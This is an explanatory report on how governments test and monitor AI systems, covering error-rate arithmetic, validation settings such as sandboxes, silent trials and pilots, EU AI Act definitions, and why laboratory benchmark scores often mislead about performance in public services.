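# Real-World Testing and Automated Oversight of Government AI Systems

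## Government AI systems and the basic terms of testing them

Public bodies use artificial intelligence (AI) to screen benefit claims, answer questions from the public, match faces at airports and read medical scans. Real-world testing means trying such a system with the cases, users and working conditions of the service that will rely on it. In automated oversight, software records the behaviour of a system already in use, compares it with set limits, and raises an alert or restricts the system when it crosses one. *How do we test and assure AI in Government?* (2025), from the UK government's Central Digital and Data Office (CDDO), gives the basic reason for both: AI systems can work well in a laboratory and still fail in real conditions.

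US federal agencies listed more than 3,600 uses of AI in 2025, about five times as many as in 2023, according to *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), from the think tank Brookings. Agencies classed 445 of them as high-impact, the federal term for AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on rights or safety. The totals are rough because agencies report their own figures and some offices are unsure what to include. Among the projects for which agencies reported a stage, nearly 60% were pilots or had not yet gone live.

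### Four kinds of system

A fixed-rule system needs different tests from a chatbot, so the UK's Cross-Government Testing Community, a group of public-sector testers and technologists, sorts AI into four kinds. Its framework, Boban's *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI* (2025), is voluntary guidance that departments can adapt.

In a fixed-rule system, people write the decision rules directly into code. Florida's ACCESS platform, which handles eligibility for public benefits, works this way (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration*, 2026). When platforms like it failed, it was typically because someone had coded a rule wrongly. Testers can check the rules one at a time. Suppose a benefit requires income below £20,000 and savings below £5,000. Boban would test an applicant who meets both conditions, others who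 fail one or both, and one who earns exactly £20,000. A rule can pass those tests and still be unfair. For example, a rule that refuses anyone unemployed for more than six months could run exactly as written and discriminate against women who had taken maternity leave.

A predictive score comes from a model that learned its rules from past cases. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool, in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, scores families from 1 to 20 for the risk of child abuse or neglect. It uses logistic regression, a formula that weights facts about a case and combines them into a probability, and an auditor can read the weights. Most face recognition and medical imaging systems use neural networks, whose inner workings nobody can usefully read, so auditors have to feed in cases and check the outputs. One case proves little about either kind of model, since a family with a score of 18 may turn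 out to be fine, but a tester can measure how often high scores and bad outcomes go together.

Language-model assistants write answers in ordinary language. The US government launched one, America.gov, on 29 September 2026, with Google as its technology partner. It draws on more than 29,000 official sources to answer questions about benefits, forms, fees and deadlines (Oberoi, 2026, *The US government now has an AI chatbot*). For now it only gives information, but the plan is to support applications and renewals from 2027, and the president has ordered agencies to integrate many of their services with the site (Robles, 2026, *White House launches AI-powered ‘America.gov’ digital front door*). An assistant's answer can change with the wording of the question, so a tester has to try many phrasings and judge whether each answer is correct, relevant and safe.

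*Governing with agentic AI* (2026), by a group of government officials at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), describes an agent as software that takes actions. A person sets the goal and the boundaries, and the software plans the steps and uses other tools to carry them out. Ukraine's Diia.AI is an early and fairly modest example. When a user types a request for an income certificate, the agent fills in the data and sends the document to the user's email and online account, according to *A year of AI-driven transformation*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation. In May 2026 the ministry added residency certificates and notices of traffic fines with a payment link, according to its announcement *Diia.AI on mobile* (2026). More than 200,000 people have used the service, but that figure doesn't measure how often the agent got things right.

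A service can also change from one kind to another. Estonia's Bürokratt began as a chatbot with hand-written rules, and its developers are now adding a language model that can query government data by itself. Tests of the rule-based version provide very little evidence of how the new version will behave.

### What is particular to government use

Someone who dislikes a bank's chatbot can change banks, and the bank notices when it loses customers. A person whose benefit office wrongly stops a payment usually has no other office to go to, so a public service can repeat the same mistake for years without that signal. Somebody therefore has to test for these errors.

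Government decisions also carry legal force. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress, reports in *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) that the federal definition of high-impact AI covers decisions with a "legal, material, binding, or significant effect" on interests such as civil rights and safety. In most democracies, officials must give reasons for a consequential decision so that the person affected can contest it. An AI system that produces a correct score without a usable explanation may therefore still fail.

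A public service has to work for everyone entitled to it, while a business can design for its typical customer. Boban singles out people with dyslexia or learning disabilities because AI tools are often designed for people who read and write fluently. In a large service, even a low error rate can affect many people. Diia, the wider Ukrainian platform, has about 23 million users, so a fault that hit one user in a thousand would affect 23,000 people.

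Finally, agencies often use models that belong to someone else. Among federal AI uses for which agencies disclosed the origin, Brookings found that contractors were involved in about 63%, and in 72% of those fully deployed. Rystrøm and colleagues warn that agencies may rely on the vendor's general test scores and skip their own local tests. They cite New York City's MyCity chatbot, which ran on outside models and wrongly told business owners they could take a cut of their workers' tips.

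An agency that wants to test an AI system may be unable to. Officials at the Federal Emergency Management Agency bought a tool for drafting disaster plans through an existing contract, because a new one would have taken too long, and the terms did not let them require tests from the vendor after the award. In another of GAO's cases, a vendor added a chatbot to maintenance software without the agency asking for one, so the agency had no stated requirement to test it against. Federal guidance describes a better arrangement, in which the agency tests the product on data that the vendor cannot see and that resembles the live service's data as closely as possible.

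### The model and the system around it

A model is the trained part of an AI system that turns an input into a score or a piece of text. The system is everything the public service runs: the model plus the databases, filters, screens and staff procedures connected to it.

The model is only one part of Diia.AI. It is Gemini 2.0 Flash, a general-purpose Google model that developers tuned further on material from Ukraine's digital services. OECD's *Diia.AI* (2026) records that a filter checks every query and blocks harmful or suspicious ones, and that the state registries stay isolated from the cloud. According to the ministry's *A global case study from Google* (2026), a gateway between the user and the model strips out raw personal data, so the model works only with anonymised information. Any of these other parts can cause a bad result even when the model works perfectly. For example, the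 registry may hold an old address, or the filter may block a reasonable question.

A system's behaviour can also change while its model stays the same. America.gov at first contradicted false claims by President Trump, including that he won the 2020 election. Within days it had stopped answering certain political questions, according to The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026). The cause is not public, but a new instruction or filter would have been enough, without any change to the model. A test report from launch day would already have been out of date.

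Boban distinguishes between testing, evaluation and assurance. Testing checks the whole system, including its data flows, connections and user interface. Evaluation assesses how well the model performs against agreed qualities such as accuracy and fairness. Assurance is the justified confidence, based on both, that the system is safe, fair and accountable. The terms overlap somewhat, since the framework also uses "evaluation" for interpreting test evidence, and outside the framework people often say "testing" for all of it.

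Verification means checking whether developers built the system to its specification, and validation means checking whether the system is fit for its intended use in real conditions. A benefits calculator built to a specification that contains last year's income limit would pass verification but fail validation.

### Counting right and wrong answers

To evaluate a system, testers need the ground truth, which is the correct answer for each case. In an invented example, a benefits office receives 1,000 applications, and a model scores each one from 0 to 100 for how likely it is to contain an error. Caseworkers then investigate all 1,000 thoroughly and find errors in 50. The base rate, which is the share of all cases that truly have the property the system looks for, is 5%.

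The office also has to choose a threshold, the score above which the system flags an application for review. It picks 70. Testers then compare the flags with the caseworkers' findings and sort the applications into four groups in a table called a confusion matrix.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application contains an error | 40 (true positives) | 10 (false negatives) | 50 |
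| Application is correct | 95 (false positives) | 855 (true negatives) | 950 |

The basic rates all come from these four numbers:

- **False positive rate:** the share of correct applications that the system wrongly flags, 95 ÷ 950 = 10%.
- **Recall:** the share of real errors that it catches, 40 ÷ 50 = 80%.
- **Precision:** the share of flagged applications that really contain an error, 40 ÷ 135, or about 30%.
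- **Accuracy:** the share of all applications that it sorts correctly, 895 ÷ 1,000 = 89.5%.

Accuracy is probably the least useful measure here, although it sounds the most impressive. Because 950 of the applications are fine, a program that never flagged anything would be 95% accurate and catch no errors. Precision is closer to what the public would notice, which is that about seven in ten of the people under review did nothing wrong.

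Moving the threshold reduces one kind of mistake but increases another. Suppose that at a threshold of 85 the system catches 30 errors and wrongly flags 38 correct applications. Precision rises to about 44% and 57 fewer blameless applicants face a review, but the system now misses 20 errors instead of 10. Which threshold is better depends on how much a review burdens the applicant and how much a missed error harms the public. Weighing the two is a policy choice that no formula can settle, even when it looks like just a software setting.

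The base rate matters just as much. If only 10 of the 1,000 applications had contained errors, the same model at the original threshold, with the same recall and false positive rate, would have caught 8 of them and wrongly flagged 99 correct ones. Precision would have fallen to about 7%.

In practice, the hard part is establishing the ground truth. No office investigates every application, and if caseworkers check only the flagged ones, they never find the 10 false negatives. For a chatbot, there may be no single correct answer. Diia.AI invites users to mark a reply as effective or ineffective. This feedback is helpful but a weak substitute for ground truth, because a user who receives a plausible wrong answer may well mark it as effective.

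### From the laboratory to the service

These numbers describe one batch of cases at one time. Drift is a change over time in the cases, or in how they relate to the correct answers, that can make a model less accurate. A model trained on last year's benefit applications may start to miss errors when more applicants have irregular earnings, or when the government changes the rules on what counts as income.

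A cautious agency therefore gathers evidence in stages. It begins with a laboratory test, which often scores the model on a benchmark, a fixed set of items with known answers. The next stage is a silent trial, in which the model scores live or recent applications, but caseworkers decide them as usual and the scores affect nobody. If the results are still good, the agency may run a live pilot, in which the flags decide who faces a review, but only for a limited time and perhaps in a single office. After full launch, monitoring software checks the system's inputs, outputs and errors for signs of drift or malfunction. When the software raises an alert, the agency needs to respond, for example by moving the threshold, retraining the model, sending cases back to staff or switching the system off.

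Services do not always follow this order. Diia.AI was still in open beta when it reached mobile phones, so people were receiving official documents from a system that the ministry was asking them to help test. Sometimes a trial rightly ends with the system being dropped. The US Department of Veterans Affairs tested software that searched veterans' survey responses for signs of suicidal thinking, decided that it did not improve on existing tools enough to justify the cost, and retired it in January 2023 before it entered full service. Officials told GAO that they had not written down what they learned, although the department was buying several other AI tools for suicide prevention.

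## What counts as a real-world validation environment

Agencies use the words pilot, sandbox, testbed and trial loosely, so the name of a test reveals little about what it can prove. A real-world validation environment is a test setting with the service's own cases, users and working conditions. Five questions turn that definition into something a reader can apply to a particular test:

- Are the cases real?
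- Are the users real?
- Do the usual staff follow the usual procedure?
- Does the output have consequences?
- Does the test last long enough for conditions to vary?

To count as real-world validation, a test must at least run the system on live or recent cases from the service itself, with any typing errors, missing pages and contradictory dates left in. The test's other features determine what it can show. For example, a test with no real users can still be useful, but it can't show how users will behave.

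A system's users may be caseworkers, as with a risk score, or members of the public, as with a chatbot. Procedure matters because a caseworker with fifteen minutes per file may accept a flag that a specialist with more time would reject. Consequences also change behaviour. Caseworkers may take more care when a real payment depends on their answer, and applicants may change what they declare once they learn what triggers a review.

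The length of a test matters partly because a short test may include too few errors to measure a model's performance precisely. Suppose the benefits office's 1,000 applications in the earlier example were one month's intake. The model's recall of 80% rests on only 50 faulty applications. The usual 95% margin of error for a proportion *p* measured on *n* cases is about 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which here is 1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2/50), or 11 percentage points either way. Six months of applications would include about 300 faulty ones, which would shrink the margin to about 4.5 points, and the test would also cover some seasonal changes in who applies. Performance on small groups would still be hard to measure. If one applicant in fifty is self-employed, and they make errors at the same rate as everyone else, six months will produce only about six faulty applications from them.

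### Eight environments compared

The answers below are typical ones, and a particular test may do better or worse.

| Environment | Real cases? | Real users? | Usual staff and procedure? | Consequences? | Long enough? | Risk to the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data | No | No | No | No | No | Almost none |
| Replay of past cases | Yes, but old | No | No | No | Can span years | Privacy |
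| Staff sandbox | Rarely | Staff only | No | No | Weeks or months | Low if isolated |
| Recruited testers | Realistic tasks | Stand-ins | Partly | No | Hours or days | Low |
| Regulatory sandbox | Depends on the plan | Depends | Depends | Depends | Depends | From none to that of a live pilot |
| Silent trial | Yes | No | Yes, but without the AI | No | If planned | Privacy |
| Live pilot | Yes | Yes | Usually | Yes | Often too short | Wrong decisions, for a limited group |
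| Randomised introduction | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Usually months | Wrong decisions, for the group with the AI |

Synthetic data consists of artificial records that resemble real ones. It lets testers produce hundreds of examples of a situation that arises once a year, and *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI*, the UK testers' framework, suggests it for rare but critical scenarios. Its weakness is that testers choose the mix of cases, which affects precision. If half of 1,000 synthetic applications contain errors, a model with 80% recall and a 10% false positive rate will flag 400 faulty applications and 50 correct ones, for a precision of 89%. In the benefits office, where 5% of applications contain errors, the same model's precision was about 30%.

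Replay runs the system on closed cases from the archive. It gives a realistic base rate and can cover several years of cases in an afternoon. But the "correct" answers are usually what officials decided at the time, so a model that repeats their mistakes scores well. Archived files may also contain information that nobody had when the case was open, such as an investigator's later note, and a model that uses such information will appear more capable than it is. Replay therefore does not quite count as real-world validation, though it is probably the most useful earlier test for the effort involved.

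Recruited testers can show whether people understand a chatbot's answers or give up halfway through a form. NIST, the US standards institute, used testers this way in its ARIA pilot. But giving testers a task reveals part of the answer. A volunteer told to ask about housing support already knows it exists, while someone behind on the rent may type "landlord letter what do I do".

*A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* describes silent trials as prospective, meaning that testers score new cases as they come in. McCradden, London and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in context*, link such trials to a major gap in medical AI, the shortage of local evidence on performance, equity and safety. A silent trial can fill part of that gap because it measures accuracy on the hospital's own patients, but it can't show what doctors would do with the output.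 Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports that a global review found huge variation in how researchers run silent trials and what they measure.

In a live pilot, staff see the system's output and act on it, so testers can also observe the human response. But a pilot often can't show what caused a change. If overpayments fall in the pilot office, the reason might be the model, a new manager or a change in the rules. In a randomised introduction, testers assign offices or individual cases at random to the AI system or the old procedure, so that other influences affect both groups about equally, and then compare the results. Randomising by case has a flaw, because a caseworker who sees flags on some files may learn to look for the same signs in the rest. Randomising by office mostly avoids this problem but requires many offices. Neither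 design provides much evidence about very rare harms.

### The EU's definition

The EU AI Act uses the term "testing in real-world conditions", which the European Commission's online text of *Article 3* defines as the temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or other simulated environment. The test must aim to gather reliable data and to check whether the system conforms to the Act.

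Whether a test counts as real-world determines which rules apply. The Act exempts research and testing before a system goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's copy of Article 2. A real-world test that meets the Act's conditions doesn't count as putting the system into service, so a provider can try a system on real people before meeting all the duties that apply at launch.

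The definition excludes synthetic data and probably replayed cases, although the Act does not specify what makes conditions "real-world". The Act defines a "subject" as a person who participates in the test, and informed consent as that person's voluntary agreement after learning the relevant facts. A subject need not be a user of the software, as with an applicant whose file the model scores for a caseworker to read.

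The "intended purpose" includes the context and conditions of use, but the provider specifies these in its instructions and technical documents. A test could follow those instructions exactly and still fail to reflect how a busy office works. The definition also has no requirement about consequences, so a silent trial and a live pilot could both fit it.

The largest difference concerns time. "Temporary" sets an upper limit, which is six months with one possible extension for tests outside a regulatory sandbox under *Article 60* of the EU AI Act. The definition sets no minimum, but a test that is too short would fail the question about varying conditions. Two weeks of testing in one quiet office could satisfy the EU definition and still give the agency very little useful evidence. The provider's testing plan may fill some of these gaps, because it has to describe the places, population and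 period that the test covers.

Conformity is also a narrower aim than usefulness. A model could meet every requirement of the Act and still save caseworkers no time.

### Staff sandboxes and shared testbeds

California runs a well-documented staff sandbox for generative AI. In 2024 the state paid five companies $1 each to test tools over six months, according to StateScoop's *California announces 6-month trial of generative AI tools inside state government*. The projects included highway traffic management, a tax call centre, language access and inspections of health care facilities. Vendors worked alongside state teams on "real, publicly available data", according to the State of California's *California signs partnerships to utilize GenAI* (2024).

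StateTech's *AI Sandboxes Let State Government Employees Experiment Safely* (2025) describes California's sandboxes, which give each project its own cloud environment with 20 terabytes of storage and no connection to state systems. A senior security administrator monitors activity inside. The department that wants the tool supplies staff to use and judge it, while the state's Office of Data and Innovation runs the user research. The state's administrative manual requires executive departments to run proofs of concept for generative AI in an approved sandbox, never in a production environment, and to test only on public data.

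The California Department of Technology's *CDT Recognized for Innovation in Government AI* (2025) calls this sandbox a realistic testing environment. How realistic it is depends on the project. Public traffic records may be close to what a highway engineer uses every day. A tool for a tax call centre, however, can be tested on published guidance but not on callers' account histories, which aren't public. It could explain the filing deadline perfectly in the sandbox and still be no help to someone whose payment has gone to the wrong account. The users are real state employees, but they have no callers waiting, and a wrong answer has no consequences for anyone.

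Judged by the five questions, California's sandbox is a screening stage, not a real-world validation environment. It is still well worth having, because a department can find out for a dollar that a tool cannot do the job, and no resident's data leaves the state's systems. Massachusetts set up a sandbox for similar reasons. The state's chief information officer, Jason Snyder, told Government Technology that many public AI applications keep users' data for training and that "data is not ours to share".

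Several agencies can also share one testbed. In *Creating an AI Testbed for Government*, Huang (2022) proposed a federal testbed for AI models that serve US citizens, arguing that the country had no uniform way to check that such systems were secure and robust. In August 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for the federal government, launched a platform called USAi, which is rather different from Huang's proposal. It offers chat, coding and document-summary tools so that government employees can compare models, which GSA's *AI in action* (2025) likens to a test drive before a purchase. By June 2026 more than 25 agencies had joined, according to MeriTalk (2026), and GSA planned to start charging them in the 2027 fiscal year.

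A shared testbed saves every agency from building its own, and it lets a small agency try models it could not evaluate alone. But a summary tool that works for one agency's staff may fail on another's medical files. GSA seems to recognise this. In March 2026 it signed an agreement with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a part of NIST, to develop ways of evaluating models within "real-world user workflows" on USAi, as NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026) reports. If that works, USAi could provide evidence about staff and procedure that an isolated sandbox cannot, though it would still not test a service on the public.

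### A regulatory sandbox without live users

In a regulatory sandbox, a public authority supervises the development and testing of an AI system for a limited time. The idea dates from British financial regulation in 2016. *AI regulatory sandboxes* (Marcelin, 2026) notes that Spain was the only EU country with an AI sandbox in operation as of August 2025. That sandbox hosted 12 high-risk systems, which are subject to the AI Act's strictest rules short of a ban.

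Suppose a company building a tool to rank applicants for public housing joins a sandbox where the regulator reads its documents, explains which duties apply and comments on its plans, but the tool never ranks any applicants. For this sandbox, the answer to all five questions is no. The data-protection sandboxes in France, Norway and Denmark are broadly of this type, consisting mainly of dialogue with the regulator.

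The advice could stop the company from training its model on data it has no right to use, a mistake no accuracy test would catch. But the company gets no measurement of how well the tool ranks people, and a housing agency that sees "completed a regulatory sandbox" in a bid could easily assume that this had been measured.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, allows a sandbox to include testing in real-world conditions but does not require it. If a sandbox includes such testing, the provider and the authority must incorporate the testing plan into the sandbox plan they agree on. The housing agency should therefore ask for the sandbox plan and the number of real applicants in the test.

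### A deployment under the name of a test

New Jersey also calls its AI assistant a sandbox. The state hosts it on its own infrastructure and doesn't allow state data to be used to train outside models. But about 20% of state employees have used the assistant, and they entered more than half a million prompts in its first year. According to StateTech, staff used AI to rewrite emails for the Department of Labor, which drew responses 35% faster, and to help translate unemployment forms into Spanish. Members of the public receive what the assistant writes after employees review it.

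Employees are using the assistant for their real work, and the results have consequences. This counts as a deployment under the five questions, and probably a fairly low-risk one. It is weaker as a test because neither of the reported figures measures how often the assistant makes mistakes. The satisfaction rating above 80% shows that employees like the assistant, and the faster responses suggest that clearer emails help.

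Labels such as "pilot" or "beta" matter more when a system makes important decisions. People tend to forgive mistakes in a pilot, and an agency may put off a full evaluation because the system has not officially launched. Ukraine's Diia.AI, for example, issued official documents while still in open beta. An agency can justify the label by limiting the number of people involved, setting an end date, writing down in advance what would count as failure, and giving someone the authority to stop the test.

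The pilot of Poppy, California's assistant for state employees, ended much more cleanly than most. According to the California Department of Technology's *Poppy Pilot*, the state made the pilot read-only on 1 August 2026, closed it after 30 September and then permanently deleted its data. However, the department was already preparing the production launch while it wound the pilot down, so the closing date marked a handover to production rather than a point when the state might still have decided against launching.

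### Why testers put the riskiest stage last

More realistic tests usually expose the public to more risk, because the features that make a test realistic also let the system's errors affect people. An agency can't learn how a family copes with a wrongly delayed payment unless it lets the system delay payments. The main exception is a silent trial, in which the agency runs the system on real cases but doesn't act on the output. The agency still has to process personal data, and it faces a difficult decision about what to do when the system detects something serious that staff have missed.

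Careful testers therefore look for each fault at the stage where finding it does the least harm. Suppose the benefits model's false positive rate is 10% in laboratory tests but 20% on live applications. If an agency that receives 20,000 applications a month, 19,000 of them correct, found this out only at full launch, it would wrongly send 3,800 people to review in the first month. A pilot on 1,000 applications would wrongly send 190, and a silent trial would reveal the same fault without affecting anyone.

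That arithmetic is why the silent trial comes before the pilot. Synthetic data and replay come first because they are cheap and expose nobody to a wrong decision. Staff or recruited testers then find confusing screens and unhelpful answers before the silent trial begins. A randomised introduction can follow the pilot if the agency needs to know whether the system improves results.

Before the pilot, staff also need to know that they can stop the system. *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI* includes an operational acceptance test in which teams check that the system has an emergency stop and a manual fallback, and that they can measure how long a complete shutdown takes. The framework scales all testing to the possible harm, so a tool that corrects typing errors can skip most of these stages.

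A silent trial can test only the opening question of each chatbot conversation, because a person's second question depends on the chatbot's first answer. A benefits model doesn't have this problem, since it receives the same file whether or not anybody sees its score. One compromise is to let the chatbot draft replies that an employee checks before sending. This exposes the public to fewer mistakes, but it tests the chatbot and the employee together, so the results will look too good if the agency later removes the employee.

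## Why laboratory scores often fail to predict performance in public services

A laboratory score measures how a model performed on one set of cases under one set of conditions. Both are different in a public service, so the score can overstate or understate how well the model will perform there. An agency can correct for some of the differences with arithmetic, but others appear only when real staff and users are involved.

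### A different base rate

Precision falls when true cases are rare, as the benefits office example showed, and an agency can use a simple formula to predict by how much. Suppose a model has a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 20%. On 1,000 test applications, half of them faulty, it flags 400 faulty applications and 100 sound ones, so 80% of its flags are correct.

On 1,000 of the office's own applications, of which 5% contain errors, the same model flags 40 faulty ones and 190 correct ones. Only 17% of the applications it flags contain errors, although its accuracy is 80% on both sets.

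To get the general formula, call the base rate *b*, the recall *r* and the false positive rate *f*. Among *N* applications, *Nb* contain an error, and the model flags *rNb* of those. The other *N*(1 − *b*) are correct, and the model wrongly flags *fN*(1 − *b*) of them. Precision is the right flags divided by all flags, and *N* cancels out:

precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

For the benefits office this gives 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.19), or 17%.

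Dividing the right flags by the wrong ones gives a version that is easier to use in one's head:

right flags / wrong flags = (*b* / (1 − *b*)) × (*r* / *f*)

The model catches 80% of errors and wrongly flags 20% of correct applications, so a flag multiplies the odds of an error by 0.8/0.2 = 4. In the test set the odds started at 1 to 1 and became 4 to 1, but in the office they started at 1 to 19 and became only 4 to 19. To get four right flags for every wrong one in the office, a model that caught 80% of errors could wrongly flag only about 1% of correct applications.

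Test sets often contain a much higher share of positive cases than a service would see, because collecting enough of them at the natural rate takes a large sample. At a base rate of 5%, testers need 1,000 cases to get 50 positive ones. *Program Synthesis Dialog Agents for Interactive Decision-Making* (2025) includes a test set on eligibility for New York City benefits in which 8 of 15 cases qualify for a rent exemption for disabled people and 4 of 8 for a childcare tax credit. Such a test set can show whether software can apply the rules, but not how many of its positive answers would be right among real applicants.

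This gap is the easiest to close. The vendor needs to report recall and the false positive rate separately, not just a single accuracy figure, so that the agency can put its own base rate into the formula. The calculation assumes that both rates will be the same in the service as in the laboratory, which depends on who the applicants are.

### A different population

Recall is an average over all the faulty forms in the test set. Suppose the model catches 85% of the faulty forms from salaried applicants but only 35% of those from self-employed applicants. If salaried applicants submitted 90% of the faulty forms in the test set, overall recall is 0.9 × 85% + 0.1 × 35% = 80%. In an office where each group submits half of the faulty forms, the same model has a recall of 60%.

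Even real cases may not represent everyone who applies to a service. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025) draws on 50 decisions from CalFresh, California's version of the federal food-assistance programme SNAP. The researchers picked cases that covered five kinds of rule, including income, citizenship and student status. All 50 came from people who had contested a decision, so the data leave out anyone who was wrongly refused and gave up, as well as anyone whose application went smoothly.

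A test set can also give topics the wrong weight. *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (Majithia, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) presents 22,066 questions and answers about UK government services. A language model wrote nine pairs for each page collected from the government's website, gov.uk. Topics with more pages therefore count for more, even if hardly anyone needs those pages. A chatbot could do well on this benchmark and still be weak on the few questions that make up most of its traffic.

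Collecting more representative data is the obvious remedy, but it can be slow. Legara, Jose and Martinez (2026), in *Beyond Model Readiness*, describe a tool that estimates young pupils' body measurements from photographs so schools can refer children who may need help. One school visit produced enough data for an early model within the project's first two months. The team decided against a faster rollout because the data covered too few of the settings where the tool would have to work. Expanding to more schools took over six more months, mostly for approvals, coordination and access.

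### A label that stands in for what matters

Testers score a model against labels, and a label is often a substitute for what matters to the service. In the benefits office, the label records whether a caseworker found an error. A £3 error counts as much as a £3,000 overpayment, so a model could score well by finding hundreds of trivial errors.

Chatbot scores have a similar problem. Majithia and colleagues adapted a method called FActScore, which checks the factual statements in an answer against a trusted source. An answer with nine correct statements and one wrong deadline would score 90%, but a person who relied on it could miss the deadline. The researchers also adjusted their instructions so that the model answers in the dataset would not refer people to other authorities unnecessarily. This makes facts easier to check, but in a real service the best reply is sometimes to tell the person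 to call the tax office.

A benchmark's answer key can also be wrong. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (2026) compared AI tools on surveys of state law, using a US Department of Labor report as the answer key. One tool, STARA, correctly identified legal provisions that the report had left out, but the original key counted them as errors, so an agency that trusted the key would have underrated the tool. Other errors were real, such as reading a law on child-support deductions as permission to recover food-assistance debts from unemployment payments. Researchers had to check the statutes to tell which errors were real.

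For some tasks, experts may not agree on the correct label. SNAP applicants in *AI Trust Reshaping Administrative Burdens* (2025) reported that caseworkers interpreted the same policy differently. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026) describes work with a large Canadian child welfare agency, where language models could trace the main themes of a case but could not correctly identify which case notes were relevant to the family's goals, especially in complex cases. The researchers attribute this to the professional discretion the task requires. If two experienced social workers would choose different notes, a model's score depends partly on which of them wrote the labels.

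### What people actually type

Questions written by a language model tend to be grammatical and full of the right keywords, while people's own questions are often chatty, long or ambiguous. Majithia and colleagues tried to narrow the gap by basing the style of their questions on posts from public forums, mainly Reddit. That probably helps, although people who ask for advice on Reddit may not write like people who don't. Each test item is also a single question, with no conversation before or after it.

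Other test sets include whole conversations. *RADAR* (2026) covers 20 government services, from renewing a driving licence to contesting a tax assessment, with an opening query and two or three follow-ups for each. The conversations are standardised, which makes models easy to compare, but someone who has misunderstood the first answer may ask a follow-up that isn't in the script.

*HoosierHelp* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that help people find social services, includes simulated users with different habits. The "rambling" user adds at least one off-topic remark to every follow-up answer, such as a comment about laundry or a phone notification. The instructions forbid these remarks from mentioning a town, a date, a document or a service need unless it belongs to the user's profile. This keeps the correct answer clear but makes the rambling fairly harmless. A real caller might mention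 that her sister got help in the next county, and the agent might then search the wrong county.

### What staff do with the output

In many services the model only advises and a member of staff decides, so testing the model by itself can't show how many people will be wrongly judged. In the benefits office example, the model correctly flags 40 applicants and wrongly flags 190. If caseworkers have time to investigate and reject 90% of the wrong flags, 19 blameless applicants end up with a finding against them. If caseworkers are rushed and reject only half, 95 do.

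Conversely, caseworkers may start dismissing flags without much thought when five out of six turn out to be wrong, and the service then misses most of the errors that the model caught.

*Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification* (Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz, 2026) describes a hypothetical public rail operator that uses AI to rank job applicants. Recruiters with too many applications come to trust the top of the list. A chatbot's summary may shape their view of a candidate before they open the application. Even a moderately accurate ranking model could have a very large effect on who gets hired, because nobody reads past the first page of names.

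Some experimental evidence suggests that a chatbot's accuracy affects how well caseworkers perform with it. *Due Process on Hold* (2026) cites a randomised trial in which a chatbot helped caseworkers answer factual questions when the chatbot was accurate. The paper adds that how best to combine caseworkers and chatbots remains an important problem. An agency can't work out their combined accuracy by adding or averaging their separate scores, so it has to test them together.

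### Different answers to the same question

A language model can answer the same question correctly one day and incorrectly the next. Most benchmarks report how often a model is right on a single try, which hides this inconsistency.

Google researchers designed a test to expose inconsistent answers from AI models. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) used 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. On a single try, the five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly. When the researchers required them to be right across repeated tries and related variants, the same five averaged 85.8%.

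A small error rate can matter a lot when a model has to be right repeatedly. If it is right with probability *p* on each try, and the tries are independent, the chance that it is right *k* times in a row is *p*<sup>*k*</sup>. At 97%, it gets four tries in a row right about 89% of the time. But if a model always fails on the same 3% of questions and never on the others, it still answers 97% of them correctly every time, however often testers repeat them. Both models score 97% on a single try. Consistent errors are easier for a public service to deal with, because testers can find the bad questions once and fix them. With random errors, which may not show up during testing at all, two neighbours in identical circumstances can receive different advice about the same benefit.

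The drop may not be the same size for government chatbots. The researchers kept a starting question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong in four tries, so ordinary questions should produce fewer failures. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, which matters more for a system that reads photographed documents than for one that handles typed questions. An agency can cheaply measure the drop in its own system by running each test question several times and counting how many the system gets right every time.

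### One application, three kinds of test

NIST's pilot with recruited testers compared laboratory and field results directly. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) reports that five organisations submitted seven applications to the pilot, ARIA 0.1. The three tasks were discussing a TV series without giving away the plot (TV Spoilers), suggesting food that suits the user's diet (Meal Planner), and helping to plan a trip (Pathfinder). None is a government service. NIST chose them as safe substitutes for more serious risks. For example, plot twists stand in for private information, and invented landmarks stand in for any falsehood that a model states confidently.

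Each application went through three levels of testing. In model testing, NIST used a fixed list of prompts. In red teaming, people tried to make the application break its rules. In field testing, people used it for a goal of their own, such as planning a meal they might really cook, and then filled in a questionnaire. Seven annotators assessed 508 dialogues across the three levels.

NIST combined the results in a Contextual Robustness Index, which runs from 0 to 10, with higher scores meaning more risk. Individual items, such as whether the application broke a rule or gave a useful answer, feed into separate scores for annotators and users, which then feed into a score for each level of testing. In the examples that NIST (2025) published, the field score is the average of the annotators' and users' scores, and the overall score is the worst of the three levels' scores.

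| Application | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pathfinder | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 | 2.88 |
| TV Spoilers | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 | 4.29 |
| Meal Planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 6.30 |

The meal planner looked much riskier in model testing than in the field, while the TV application looked safer. A buyer who saw only the model testing results would have worried too much about the meal planner and too little about the TV application.

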